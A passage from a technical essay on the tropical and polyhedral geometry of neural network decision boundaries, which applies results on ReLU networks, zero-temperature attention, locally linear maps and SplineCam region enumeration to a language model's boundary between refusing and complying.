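At a boundary point, $f = g + c$, so the largest term of $f$ equals the largest term of $g + c$. If these terms are different affine functions, they tie for the maximum, so the point lies on the hypersurface.

The word "different" matters, and the more general version that Zhang and colleagues prove in their supplement requires that no term of $f$ be identical to a term of $g + c$. The proposition omits this condition. The score $\text{ReLU}(x)$ with threshold zero violates it, because 0 is a term of $f = \max(0, x)$ and also the only term of $g$. The score is zero on the whole half-line $x \le 0$, but the hypersurface of $\max(0, x)$ is the single point 0. A tiny change to the threshold avoids the problem, so the problem is unlikely to arise by chance in a trained network whose output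 layer has no ReLU.

### Why containment is weaker than equality

The hypersurface can include points where the decision doesn't change. In the example, the hypersurface of $\max(1, x_1, x_2, x_1 + x_2)$ has five parts. Three make up the boundary, and the other two are the rays $x_2 = 0$ with $x_1 \ge 1$ and $x_1 = 0$ with $x_2 \ge 1$. On the first ray, $x_1$ ties with $x_1 + x_2$. Both are terms of $f$, so the network refuses on both sides of the ray, and crossing it only switches the second gate on or off.

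Two networks can even have the same hypersurface and different boundaries. Consider

$$s'(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 1$$

Here $f = \max(x_2, x_1 + x_2)$ and $g = \max(1, x_1)$, with a threshold of zero. They contain the same four terms as before, so the hypersurface is the same, but $x_1$ now belongs to $g$. The boundary consists of the ray $x_2 = 1$ with $x_1 \le 0$, the same diagonal segment, and the ray $x_2 = 0$ with $x_1 \ge 1$. At (2, −1), the original network refuses and this network complies.

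The missing information is which side of the subtraction each term comes from. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024), in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks*, record this by giving terms of the first polynomial a plus sign and terms of the second a minus sign. They prove that the boundary is exactly the part of the hypersurface where a plus term ties with a minus term. They note that this result was already implicit in earlier work in real tropical geometry, the branch of the subject that records signs in this way. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) had also given an exact description in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, including for cases where terms of the two polynomials coincide.

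We can picture this result by plotting each term as a point whose coordinates are its slopes. The constant 1 goes to (0, 0), $x_1$ to (1, 0), $x_2$ to (0, 1) and $x_1 + x_2$ to (1, 1). The smallest convex shape that contains these points is called the Newton polytope, and here it is a unit square. If we raise each point to the height of its constant term, which is 1 for (0, 0) and 0 for the rest, and stretch a sheet tightly over the top, the sheet folds along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and divides the square into two triangles.

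Each of the five resulting edges corresponds to a part of the hypersurface perpendicular to it. The outer edges correspond to the rays, and the diagonal corresponds to the segment. The boundary consists of the parts whose edges join a plus to a minus. In the original network, only (0, 0) has a minus sign, so these are the three edges that meet there. In the second network, (1, 0) also has a minus sign, so the boundary comes from a different set of three edges.

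### Building the polytope from the weights

For a network with one hidden layer, the Newton polytope can be constructed directly from the weights. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*, consider two outputs, which could be the logits of a refusing and a complying token. The boundary is where they are equal. Alfarra and colleagues prove that it lies inside a tropical hypersurface whose polytope is the convex hull of two zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all sums

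$$t_1u_1 + \dots + t_pu_p, \qquad 0 \le t_j \le 1$$

for some fixed vectors $u_j$. Two vectors in the plane give a parallelogram, for example.

Each gate contributes one vector to each zonotope. Let $w_j$ be the input weights of gate $j$, and let $r_j$ and $q_j$ be its output weights to the refusing and complying logits. Apart from a shift that is the same for both zonotopes, the vectors are

$$u_j^{\text{refuse}} = (r_j^+ + q_j^-)\,w_j, \qquad u_j^{\text{comply}} = (q_j^+ + r_j^-)\,w_j$$

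where $r^+ = \max(r, 0)$ and $r^- = \max(-r, 0)$. A gate lengthens the first vector by raising the refusing logit or lowering the complying one, and lengthens the second by doing the reverse. In the example both gates feed only the refusing side, with weight 1. Their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which generate the unit square, and the complying zonotope is the single point (0, 0). The main theorem leaves out the offsets, which determine how the polytope subdivides. Alfarra and colleagues treat those in an appendix.

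Alfarra and colleagues used the construction to remove weights from image classifiers while trying to keep the boundary in place. They removed as much as 90% of the parameters in the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG16 with little loss of accuracy. They argue that preserving the polytope preserves the hypersurface, and therefore the boundary. The two small networks above are a counterexample, since they have the same polytope with the same subdivision but different boundaries. However, the procedure the researchers ran tries to preserve each zonotope separately, and that does retain the signs. The theory covers one hidden layer, and they describe their extension to deeper networks as a heuristic.

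### How large the exact description gets

Brandenburg and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of terms in the layer-by-layer construction. For two hidden layers of ten units, the bound for $g$ is $2^{210}$ terms, a 64-digit number. Piwek and colleagues trained ten networks of that shape to classify points in the plane, and the resulting functions had 190 linear pieces on average. The bound is far from tight, but it shows that the size of the expression may be only weakly related to the complexity of the function.

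Part of the problem is that $f$ and $g$ aren't unique. Adding the same tropical polynomial to both leaves their difference unchanged, but a poor choice can make both very large. *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives a better guarantee by showing that a function with $n$ inputs and $p$ pieces has a decomposition in which $f$ and $g$ have at most $p^{2n+1}$ pieces each. For 190 pieces and two inputs, that is still about 250 billion. According to *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (2024), no known finite procedure guarantees the smallest decomposition.

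Lezeau and colleagues have written software that computes the linear regions exactly. For an expression with $p$ terms in $f$ and $q$ in $g$, their algorithm needs at most $(pq)^2$ checks on polyhedra, so a thousand terms in each could require up to a trillion checks. Removing redundant terms reduces this number. They also describe a version that subdivides the input space one layer at a time, without expanding the whole network into a single expression.

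Piwek and colleagues counted the pieces of the boundary as well as the pieces of the function. These are averages over ten training runs on two-dimensional data:

| Hidden layers | Stage | Boundary pieces | All linear pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 10 units | Before training | 29 | 290 |
| 10 and 10 units | After training | 43 | 190 |
| 30 and 30 units | Before training | 90 | 2,432 |
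| 30 and 30 units | After training | 377 | 1,915 |

Training reduced the number of linear regions but increased the number that the boundary passes through. In the larger network, the share of regions it crosses rose from about 4% to 20%. The starting values are unreliable, because before training a small constant shift can move the boundary a long way. After training, most regions still lay entirely on one side of the boundary, so a complete map of the regions would mostly describe places where the decision doesn't change.

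When Piwek and colleagues trained the larger network on inputs altered to mislead it, the boundary had fewer pieces (259 instead of 377) and accuracy was higher (99.35% instead of 93.60%). They consider their method impractical for large models, especially those with many inputs or layers. Tools such as SplineCam instead compute the boundary on a two-dimensional slice of the input space.

### What a facet explains

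A facet is one flat piece of the boundary. Its vector $a_\omega$ shows which changes to the input move the score, as long as the input stays in the same region. On the ray $x_1 = 1$, the vector is (1, 0), so only the first warning sign affects the score. The point (1.2, −3) has score 0.2, and further reassurance on the second sign does not change it. On the diagonal segment, the vector is (1, 1), so the two signs add up. The point (0.7, 0.7) has score 0.4 although neither sign reaches 1 alone, and lowering either by 0.4 brings the point to the boundary.

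A single hyperplane can't represent both cases. The line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ agrees with the network wherever both inputs are positive, but it places (1.2, −3), which the network refuses, well inside the complied side. How much this disagreement matters depends on whether real requests ever have such coordinates.

Gate switches also explain the boundary's corners. According to *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023), the activation patterns of two regions that share a face differ in one entry. Crossing the face therefore switches one gate, and $a_\omega$ changes by that gate's input direction multiplied by its total downstream weight on the score. At the corner (1, 0), the second gate comes on and adds (0, 1) to the vector (1, 0), which turns the ray into the diagonal. A linear probe can't provide this kind of explanation because it has no corners to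 attribute to a gate.

The formula for a point's own region may not give the shortest way to change the decision. At (0.5, −0.1), only the first gate is on, and the local formula gives an increase of 0.5 in $x_1$. The boundary point (0.8, 0.2) is closer, at a distance of about 0.42, but it lies in the region where both gates are on. When both gates are off, $a_\omega$ is zero and gives no direction. Finding the nearest change of decision therefore requires comparing facets across regions.

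Whether a person can understand a facet also depends on what the inputs mean. Chu and colleagues could display $a_\omega$ as an image because their inputs were pixels. For a network that distinguished ankle boots from bags, the image highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot. For coats and pullovers, the network was more accurate than logistic regression, which uses a single hyperplane (86.8% against 83.9% on test images), but its features were cluttered and harder to read. Training with non-negative and sparse weights gave clearer features, which highlighted the collar and breast of the coat, with almost the same accuracy (86.7%). The formula was exact in both networks, so an exact explanation is not necessarily readable. A vector in a language model's residual stream is even harder to interpret, because its coordinates don't form a picture.

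## Carrying the geometry over to a transformer

In a ReLU network, fixing which gates are on makes the whole network an affine map, and the formulas for the boundary follow from that. Fixing the gates isn't enough in a transformer, because attention, the gated MLP and normalisation all multiply or divide numbers that change with the input, and a product of two changing numbers is not affine.

Researchers have tried to work around this problem by taking softmax to a limit where its output is all-or-nothing, by fixing the problematic factors at the values they take for a single input, and by treating a smooth gate as partial membership of two flat regions. Each approach keeps something exact, but none gives flat pieces of the original model's boundary.

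### Where piecewise linearity fails

An attention head computes a query vector $q$ from the current position, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each position it can attend to, including its own. It returns a weighted average of the values:

$$A(q) = \sum_j p_j v_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\tau}}{\sum_r e^{q \cdot k_r/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a constant, usually the square root of the query's dimension, and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. With two keys, the output moves from $v_1$ to $v_2$ as $q \cdot (k_2 - k_1)$ grows, but its progress follows an S-shaped curve with no straight segments.

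The MLP blocks in models such as Llama 3 use SwiGLU units, which output

$$\text{Swish}(w \cdot x)\,(z \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(u) = u\,\sigma(u), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Replacing Swish with its non-smooth relative, ReLU, would not make the unit piecewise linear, because of the factor $z \cdot x$. When the ReLU is on, the unit outputs $(w \cdot x)(z \cdot x)$, which is quadratic. For instance, a refusal score of $\text{ReLU}(x_1)\,x_2 - 1$ is zero along the hyperbola $x_1x_2 = 1$, which no finite set of flat pieces can form. Each additional block can double the degree of the polynomial.

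The usual form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so it maps points along a straight line onto an arc. Some edges stay flat, because dividing by a positive number can't change a sign. A gate with no offset still switches at the hyperplane $w \cdot x = 0$, and rescaling a query doesn't change which of several fixed keys has the highest score. But the division does change the size of each block's output, so the edges in later layers curve once those outputs are added back to the residual stream.

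### Attention at zero temperature

Suppose one key scores higher than all the others. The ratio of any other key's weight to the top key's is $e^{-g/\tau}$, where $g$ is the gap between their scores and $\tau$ is the temperature. This ratio approaches zero as $\tau$ does, so in the limit the head returns only the value at the top key's position.

Su and Liu (2026) work out the geometry of this limit in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*. If the keys stay fixed while the query varies, the queries for which key $j$ has the highest score form a convex polyhedron, because each comparison $q \cdot k_j \ge q \cdot k_l$ is a linear inequality. Together, these polyhedra form a power diagram.

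A power diagram starts from a set of points, or sites, $c_j$, each with a weight $w_j$. It assigns every point $q$ to the site with the smallest power distance, $\|q - c_j\|^2 - w_j$. If the weights are all equal, this is the more familiar Voronoi diagram, in which each point belongs to its nearest site. For attention, the sites are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths:

$$\|q - k_j\|^2 - \|k_j\|^2 = \|q\|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k_j$$

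The term $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every key, so the key with the smallest power distance has the highest score. Longer keys have an advantage. For example, with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$, a query at $(1, 0)$ coincides with the first key but scores 1 against it and 3 against the second, so the head attends to the second. A key that lies inside the convex hull of the others never scores higher than all of them, whatever the query.

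The function $\max_j q \cdot k_j$ is a tropical polynomial, and the walls between cells are its hypersurface. A query lies on a wall only when two or more keys tie for the highest score. Su and Liu point out that drawing a hyperplane for every pair of keys would also separate queries with the same winning key but different rankings of the losing keys, and four keys can have 24 rankings but only four winners.

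The values determine what the head returns in each cell, but not where the walls are. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) instead state that the limit is the tropical matrix product $\max_j (q \cdot k_j + v_j)$, and infer that stacked attention layers search for the best path through the tokens. But if the scores are 1 and 0 and the values are 0 and 5, the head picks the first key and returns 0, while the formula gives 5. Su and Liu show that values remain in the tropical expression only if they change exponentially as the temperature falls, which the values in a trained model don't do.

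Because the output is constant within each cell, it can jump at a wall. In a ReLU network, the refusal score is continuous, so it passes through zero wherever it changes sign. With zero-temperature attention, the score could jump from 3 to −1 when the winning key changes, which would make the wall part of the refusal boundary. A method that only solves for a score of zero inside each region would miss that part of the boundary.

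### Several heads and many layers

Each head has its own query matrix, so each divides the residual stream's space in its own way. A joint cell is a set of inputs on which every head's choice stays the same. To describe all the joint cells at once, Su and Liu add up the heads' tropical polynomials. Let $a_j^{(h)}$ be the vector for which $x \cdot a_j^{(h)}$ is the score of key $j$ in head $h$. By the rule for adding maxima,

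$$\sum_h \max_j\, x \cdot a_j^{(h)} = \max_{(j_1, \dots, j_H)} x \cdot \left(a_{j_1}^{(1)} + \dots + a_{j_H}^{(H)}\right)$$

The right side has one term for each combination of choices. The Newton polytope of the sum is the Minkowski sum of the heads' polytopes, the set of all points formed by adding one point from each. Each corner of this Minkowski sum corresponds to one joint cell.

With $N$ positions and $H$ heads there are $N^H$ combinations, but many of them may never occur. Two triangles in a plane, for example, have a Minkowski sum with at most six corners, although there are nine ways to pair their corners. Su and Liu prove that once $H$ reaches the dimension $d$ of the residual stream, the number of joint cells grows no faster than $(HN)^{d-1}$. The exponent is $d - 1$ because scaling $x$ by a positive number doesn't change any winner, which leaves only its direction to matter.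 (They illustrate the growth with three six-cornered polytopes in three dimensions and give the sum 216 corners, but the inequality in their own proof allows at most 108.)

In a model with $d = 512$ and 512 positions, a single head has at most 512 cells. Splitting the same attention parameters among eight heads raises the upper limit to $512^8$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

To count regions over $L$ layers, Su and Liu assume ReLU units in the MLP and no normalisation. In each joint cell, attention adds a constant vector to the residual stream, which keeps the map affine. The ReLU units then cut the cell into a number of pieces that doesn't depend on $N$. Each further layer can cut every existing piece again, so the exponents add up. This gives an upper bound that grows as

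$$N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L}$$

The bound also needs a technical condition, which rules out cases where a later layer's edge fills an entire region.

The bound's exponent is tight, because Su and Liu construct weights that achieve it. In their construction, each active head reads one coordinate $s$ and a shared coordinate $t$, using keys $(p_j, -p_j^2/2)$. The key with the highest score is the one whose $p_j$ is closest to $s/t$, so the head sorts inputs into $N$ bins. The attention output shifts a small box from each bin to the same place, and the MLP stretches that box back to the original range, so the next layer can divide all of the boxes again. One coordinate must serve as $t$, which leaves $d - 1$ for the heads to divide.

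For 1,000 positions, 32 heads and 32 layers, with $d$ in the thousands, the formula gives $10^{3072}$ before constants. This is a worst case over all possible weights, and it counts regions rather than pieces of the refusal boundary. The small trained ReLU networks described earlier had far fewer regions than their upper bounds allowed, and Su and Liu's proof gives no reason to expect training to produce the folding construction.

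### From the limit back to real softmax

Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the winning key is the same at every temperature, and the walls stay where they are. The output is what changes. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the winner's score and the runner-up's, let $v_i$ be the winner's value, and let $D_i$ be the distance from $v_i$ to the furthest other value. Su and Liu prove that

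$$\|A(q) - v_i\| \le D_i\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}$$

The $N - 1$ losing keys each have a weight of at most $e^{-\delta/\tau}$, so their total weight is at most $(N - 1)e^{-\delta/\tau}$. A similar bound holds for how fast the output changes with the query.

For $N = 1001$, the factor $(N-1)e^{-\delta/\tau}$ is about 6.7 at $\delta/\tau = 5$ and 0.045 at $\delta/\tau = 10$. The bound is trivial when this factor is above 1, since a weighted average of the values can't be further from $v_i$ than the furthest value is. At $\delta/\tau = 5$, the top key would have only 13% of the weight if the other 1,000 keys all tied for second place. The bound is informative only when $\delta/\tau$ is above about 6.9, and this threshold rises with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

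Even with the walls in the right place, the refusal boundary can move. Take a head with two keys and let the refusal score be a linear function of its output, equal to 3 at $v_1$ and −1 at $v_2$. At zero temperature the boundary is the wall between the cells. At a real temperature the score is $3p_1 - p_2$, which is zero when $p_1 = 1/4$, so

$$\frac{q \cdot k_1 - q \cdot k_2}{\tau} = -\ln 3 \approx -1.1$$

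The boundary is still flat and parallel to the wall, but it lies inside the second key's cell. A query just on the refusing side gives about three quarters of its weight to the value that favours compliance.

With three keys the boundary can also bend. Suppose the score is $c_1 > 0$ at the first value and negative at the other two. It is then zero where

$$c_1e^{q \cdot k_1/\tau} = |c_2|\,e^{q \cdot k_2/\tau} + |c_3|\,e^{q \cdot k_3/\tau}$$

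This curve has a rounded corner at any positive temperature $\tau$. As $\tau$ falls toward zero, the curve approaches $q \cdot k_1 = \max(q \cdot k_2,\, q \cdot k_3)$, which has two flat pieces that meet at a sharp corner. Everywhere on this limit, a term with a plus sign ties with a term with a minus sign, as in the ReLU case.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) observes that a head's output always lies in the convex hull of the values, because the weights are positive and add up to one. This holds without taking any limit. The combined output of several heads lies in the Minkowski sum of those hulls. This polytope is built from values, whereas Su and Liu's is built from keys, and it constrains the output but does not divide up the queries. The largest contribution that attention can make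 to a linear score is the sum of each head's largest contribution from any one value. If that total is too small to reverse the score, no query can reverse it through that layer's attention. The guarantee does not extend to the whole model, because the MLP and later layers also respond to the output.

### How well the assumptions fit

Su and Liu vary one query and hold the other keys constant. This setting suits the default space chosen earlier, where only the activation $h$ at the last position of the prompt varies.

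The exception is the last position's own key, since a position also attends to itself. Its score has the form $h^\top M h$, where $M$ combines the query and key matrices, while an earlier key's score is linear in $h$. The walls between earlier keys are therefore flat, but the wall between an earlier key and the position's own key is generally quadratic. Su and Liu note that this happens whenever queries and keys vary together. So even at zero temperature, attention at the last position has a purely polyhedral description only if one holds that key constant too.

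The analysis also leaves out normalisation, and its assumption of ReLU units excludes SwiGLU. Fixing the root mean square at a constant makes RMSNorm linear, and the argument then holds, but the constant is correct only for inputs with that root mean square. Su and Liu state that real attention is not piecewise affine at any positive temperature, so the region counts apply to the zero-temperature model. The error bounds cover one head at a time. Determining whether the whole model would refuse would require tracking the errors through every later layer and comparing the total with the refusal score. Near the boundary the score is close to zero, so even a small error can change its sign.

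### Freezing the model at one input

Another approach keeps the real model, with its softmax, SwiGLU units and normalisation, but describes it at only one input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, observes that each nonlinear operation is the product of a factor that depends on the input and a factor that is linear in it. RMSNorm divides $x$ by a number that depends on $x$, SwiGLU multiplies $\text{Swish}(w \cdot x)$ by $z \cdot x$, and attention multiplies its softmax weights by values that are linear in its input.

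Golden runs the model on an input $x^*$, records the first factor in each product, and treats it as a constant. What remains is linear. Differentiating it gives one matrix $J_i^+$, part of what Golden calls the detached Jacobian, for each input token. These matrices reproduce the model's final vector:

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*$$

Golden applied the method to six families of open models, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The error is about one part in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit precision. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the work, reports errors below $10^{-13}$ at double precision in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The error shrinks as numerical precision increases, as one would expect if the equation is an identity and rounding is the only source of error.

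The identity holds at $x^*$ but gives little information about other inputs. For example, a model with one input might have the refusal score $s(x) = x^2 - 4$, which changes sign at $x = 2$ for positive inputs. If we write $x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ and freeze the first factor at $x^* = 3$, the score becomes $3x - 4$. Both scores equal 5 at $x = 3$, but the frozen one changes sign at about 1.33 instead of 2. Its slope is also 3, while the true slope at $x = 3$ is 6.

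The ordinary tangent does better here. At $x = 3$ it is $5 + 6(x - 3)$, which crosses zero at 2.17. Golden correctly reports that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input fails to reproduce the output, but that product leaves out the tangent's constant term. With the constant included, the tangent matches both the output and the slope at $x^*$ by construction. The ordinary derivative is therefore better for finding which small changes would move the refusal score, although it is still an approximation away from $x^*$.

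In a ReLU network, the frozen formula stays correct until a gate switches, but in a transformer the frozen factors start to change as soon as the input does. The formula therefore generally doesn't hold throughout any region around $x^*$, and it doesn't define a boundary. Golden accepts this, calling the map "pointwise" linear and writing that it will be extremely different a short distance away.

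Golden defends the method on the grounds that real inputs are sequences of tokens, so the space between them hardly matters. This is reasonable for explaining a single prediction, but a refusal boundary concerns the difference between inputs. For two matched requests, one refused and one answered, the method gives two sets of matrices. Each set reproduces a result we already had from running the model, but neither shows where the reply changes between the two requests.

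There is some evidence that a frozen map contains information that carries over to other inputs. Golden computed one from the phrase "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and mixed its output into the processing of unrelated phrases. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B included the bridge in a trip to Arizona. Golden presents these as pilot results and gives one example for each of three models. The results suggest that the map can push a model towards a topic, which requires much less accuracy than locating a boundary.

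### Smooth gates as partial membership

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, connect smooth gates to linear regions more directly. A ReLU with input $u$ chooses the larger of two affine functions, 0 and $u$. Balestriero and Baraniuk treat the two resulting regions as clusters in a mixture of Gaussians and ask how probable it is that an input belongs to each. The probability of the "on" region is $\sigma(u)$. Weighting the two functions by their probabilities gives

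$$\sigma(u) \cdot u + (1 - \sigma(u)) \cdot 0 = \text{Swish}(u)$$

A parameter $\eta$ controls how sharp the choice is, and the formula becomes $u\,\sigma(\eta u)$. This approaches ReLU as $\eta$ grows and the straight line $u/2$ as $\eta$ goes to zero. Softmax attention makes a similar soft choice among keys. At $\tau = 1$, its weights are the membership probabilities for Gaussians centred on the keys, with higher prior probability for longer keys. Choosing only the most probable key recovers the power diagram.

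On this view the edge $u = 0$ becomes a band in which the input belongs partly to both regions. The difference between Swish and ReLU is greatest, at about 0.28, when $u$ is about 1.3 or −1.3, and falls below 0.05 once $u$ is more than about 4.5 from zero. For a gate with input weights $w$, the band therefore extends about $4.5/\|w\|$ on either side of the hyperplane. The flat regions describe the network well if most real activations fall outside such bands, but not if most fall inside several at once.

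For a single hidden layer, the description stays exact in one sense even with partial membership. The output is still $v \cdot D(Wx + b) + c$, but $D$ now contains probabilities instead of ones and zeros. Because this expression is linear in $D$, it equals the average of the affine functions for all $2^N$ patterns of $N$ gates, with each pattern weighted by the product of its gates' probabilities.

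But the weights in this average change with $x$, and an average of affine functions with changing weights isn't affine. The formula $a_\omega \cdot x + b_\omega$, which gave each facet its position and direction, no longer applies anywhere. The two-gate network from the previous section, with score $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$, shows what happens to the boundary when Swish replaces ReLU. The entries below give the value of $x_1$ at which the boundary lies:

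| Position along the boundary | ReLU | Swish, $\eta = 1$ | Swish, $\eta = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_2$ far below zero | 1 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| $x_2$ where Swish is lowest | 1 | 1.55 | 1.03 |
| $x_1 = x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The boundary barely moves with sharp gates, but it moves noticeably at $\eta = 1$. Reassuring evidence on the second sign could never offset a warning on the first in the ReLU network, but here it can, because Swish dips below zero for negative inputs. Mild reassurance at $x_2 = -1.28$ raises the threshold for refusal from 1.28 to 1.55, and the threshold falls again when the reassurance is much stronger.

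The average over regions also fails in deeper networks, because the next layer's gates respond to the averaged signal. Suppose a second-layer gate would receive 4 under one pattern and −4 under another, with equal probability. The averaged signal is 0, so Swish outputs 0, but the average of Swish's outputs for the two patterns is about 1.93. Balestriero and Baraniuk derive their probabilities one unit at a time. To treat all of a layer's gates as independent in a joint model, they require the weight vectors to be perpendicular, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

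SwiGLU also multiplies each Swish gate's output by $z \cdot x$, which their derivation doesn't cover. Making the gates hard removes the bands but leaves a quadratic function in each region. Partial membership therefore describes exactly what each Swish gate does and where its edge lies, but it doesn't make the refusal boundary polyhedral.

### The real model or a simplified copy

To get flat facets for a language model, one has to build a copy of it that is piecewise linear. Hard attention with constant keys is one ingredient, and a constant divisor for each normalisation is another. The SwiGLU product needs a substitute as well. One option is the identity

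$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4}\left((a + b)^2 - (a - b)^2\right)$$

which replaces a product with two squares, each a function of a single number. Straight segments can then approximate each square. Over the range from −4 to 4, sixteen equal segments keep the error in the product below 0.016, at the cost of up to 30 new edges for every unit. Swish needs segments of its own, as in the approach of *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, which imitates smooth units with small ReLU networks.

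The exact boundary of such a copy still limits where the original model's boundary can be. Suppose the two refusal scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ throughout some part of activation space. Wherever the copy's score is greater than $\varepsilon$ or less than $-\varepsilon$, both models are on the same side, so the original's boundary must lie in the band where the copy's score is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Near a facet with slope $a$, this band extends $\varepsilon/\|a\|$ to each side. If the scores agree to within 0.1 and the slope is 0.5 per unit of distance, the facet locates the original's boundary to within 0.2.

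The number of facets has no such guarantee, and neither do corners or explanations that trace a corner to one gate. The same smooth curve can run through the band beside five flat pieces or fifty, depending on how finely the copy approximates the original. Counting facets to test whether refusal has a complicated boundary could therefore measure the resolution of the copy instead.

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) describes a 32-dimensional linear copy of GPT-2-large. On tasks that include detecting toxicity and hate speech, the copy reproduces almost perfectly, within a given context, how the effect of a small addition to the activations depends on the layer where it occurs. But any linear score computed from a linear copy has a single hyperplane as its boundary, so we can't infer from the copy's accuracy on small effects whether the original's boundary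 bends.

A facet of the copy is best treated as a prediction about the original model, which can be tested by running the original. Placing activations slightly to either side of the facet shows whether the real refusal score changes sign there. The real score is smooth, so the angle between its gradient and the facet's normal $a$ shows whether the facet has the right orientation. A facet can be in the right place but have the wrong orientation, in which case it marks where the model starts to refuse but is a poor guide to which changes to the activation matter.

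## Computing pieces of the boundary in a large network

A piecewise-linear copy of a language model has an exact refusal boundary, but the copy has too many regions to search them all for facets to test against the original model. The practical alternative is to compute the boundary on a slice, such as a line or plane through activation space.

### Why listing every region is hopeless

Zaslavsky's theorem gives the number of regions that a single layer of gates creates. If $m$ hyperplanes in $n$ dimensions are in general position, as randomly chosen ones would be, they divide the space into

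$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{m}{i}$$

regions. For five lines in a plane, this gives the limit of $1 + 5 + 10 = 16$ mentioned earlier. Five planes in three dimensions give 26, and in five or more dimensions all 32 combinations of on and off occur.

Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 24 layers with 4,864 MLP gates each, or 116,736 gates per token position. These gates have $2^{116,736}$ on-off combinations, a number with 35,142 digits. Even one layer's hyperplanes would cut the model's 896-dimensional residual stream into about $10^{1007}$ regions.

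Far fewer patterns occur in practice. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, estimate that a typical ReLU network with $N$ gates and $d$ inputs has about $N^d/d!$ regions, regardless of its depth. Along a line, a new region starts only where some gate's input crosses zero. A typical gate's input crosses zero only a few times, so the number of regions on a line is roughly proportional to $N$.

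Their theorem bounds the average number of regions for random weights, up to a constant, and they tested trained networks by experiment. In a network with three layers of 32 gates, lines through images of handwritten digits crossed about 96 regions, one for each gate. The estimate for a plane is $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$. Training such a network to memorise random labels changed the count by only a small factor.

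The worst-case number of regions is much larger. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a line can cross at most $\prod_\ell (n_\ell + 1)$ regions, where $n_\ell$ is the number of gates in layer $\ell$. For the 96-gate network, this bound is 35,937. They also found that adding randomly labelled training points can sharply reduce the number of regions, often when the network fails to learn a useful decision boundary.

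Applying Hanin and Rolnick's estimate to Qwen2-0.5B is only a rough guide, because it ignores attention and treats the smooth gates as ReLUs:

| Part of activation space | Estimated regions |
| --- | --- |
| A line | 117 thousand |
| A plane | 6.8 billion |
| All 896 dimensions | $10^{2282}$ |

Just counting the regions exactly is #P-complete even with one hidden layer, so it is at least as hard as any NP problem. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, instead estimated the count by sampling activation patterns. This estimate may be enough to compare the complexity of two networks, but it doesn't locate the boundary.

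### SplineCam on a two-dimensional slice

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, compute every region and every piece of the decision boundary inside a polygon on a plane. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose the polygon, for example a square on the plane through three inputs.
2. Find the line where each first-layer gate's hyperplane meets the plane, then find where these lines cross each other and the polygon's edges.
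3. Sort the crossing points along each line and join neighbouring points, which gives a graph.
4. Recover the regions from the graph. Starting from an edge of the polygon, find the shortest other path between its endpoints. The edge and the path enclose one region, and the search continues from that region's other edges.
5. In each region, compute the affine map $A_\omega x + b_\omega$ from the input to the current layer's output. A next-layer gate with weights $w$ and offset $b$ switches where $w \cdot (A_\omega x + b_\omega) + b = 0$, which is another line on the plane. Use these lines to subdivide the region as before, and repeat for each layer.
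6. After the last hidden layer, find where the output score is zero in each region. The part of that line inside the region is a piece of the boundary.

For a randomly initialised network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 gates, SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. By Zaslavsky's formula, 1,000 lines in general position divide a whole plane into 500,501 regions, so the chosen square contained about a quarter as many. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find about 1,000 regions. For a smaller network trained to distinguish tabby cats from Egyptian cats, it took between 5 and 14 minutes per slice and found 60,455 to 119,895 regions in each. Humayun and colleagues used a machine with eight GPUs.

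Computing 6.8 billion regions would take about 80 days at the one-layer network's speed and about 90 years at VGG16's. A small polygon would contain far fewer regions, and the running time for a related network, VGG11, grew roughly in proportion to the polygon's area. But SplineCam needs a piecewise-linear network, so it would have to run on a piecewise-linear copy of the language model.

### Newer enumeration methods

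Edge subdivision, which Berzins introduced in 2023, avoids keeping a list of regions. *Polyhedral Complex Derivation from Piecewise Trilinear Networks* (Kim, 2024) explains that the method starts with the corners and edges of a cube and processes one gate at a time. If a gate's input has values $d_0$ and $d_1$ with opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, the gate switches at a fraction $|d_0|/|d_0 - d_1|$ of the way along. The method adds a corner there, splits the edge and joins new corners that belong to the same face. Many edges can be processed in parallel, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of corners, and a cube in 896 dimensions starts with $2^{896}$ of them.

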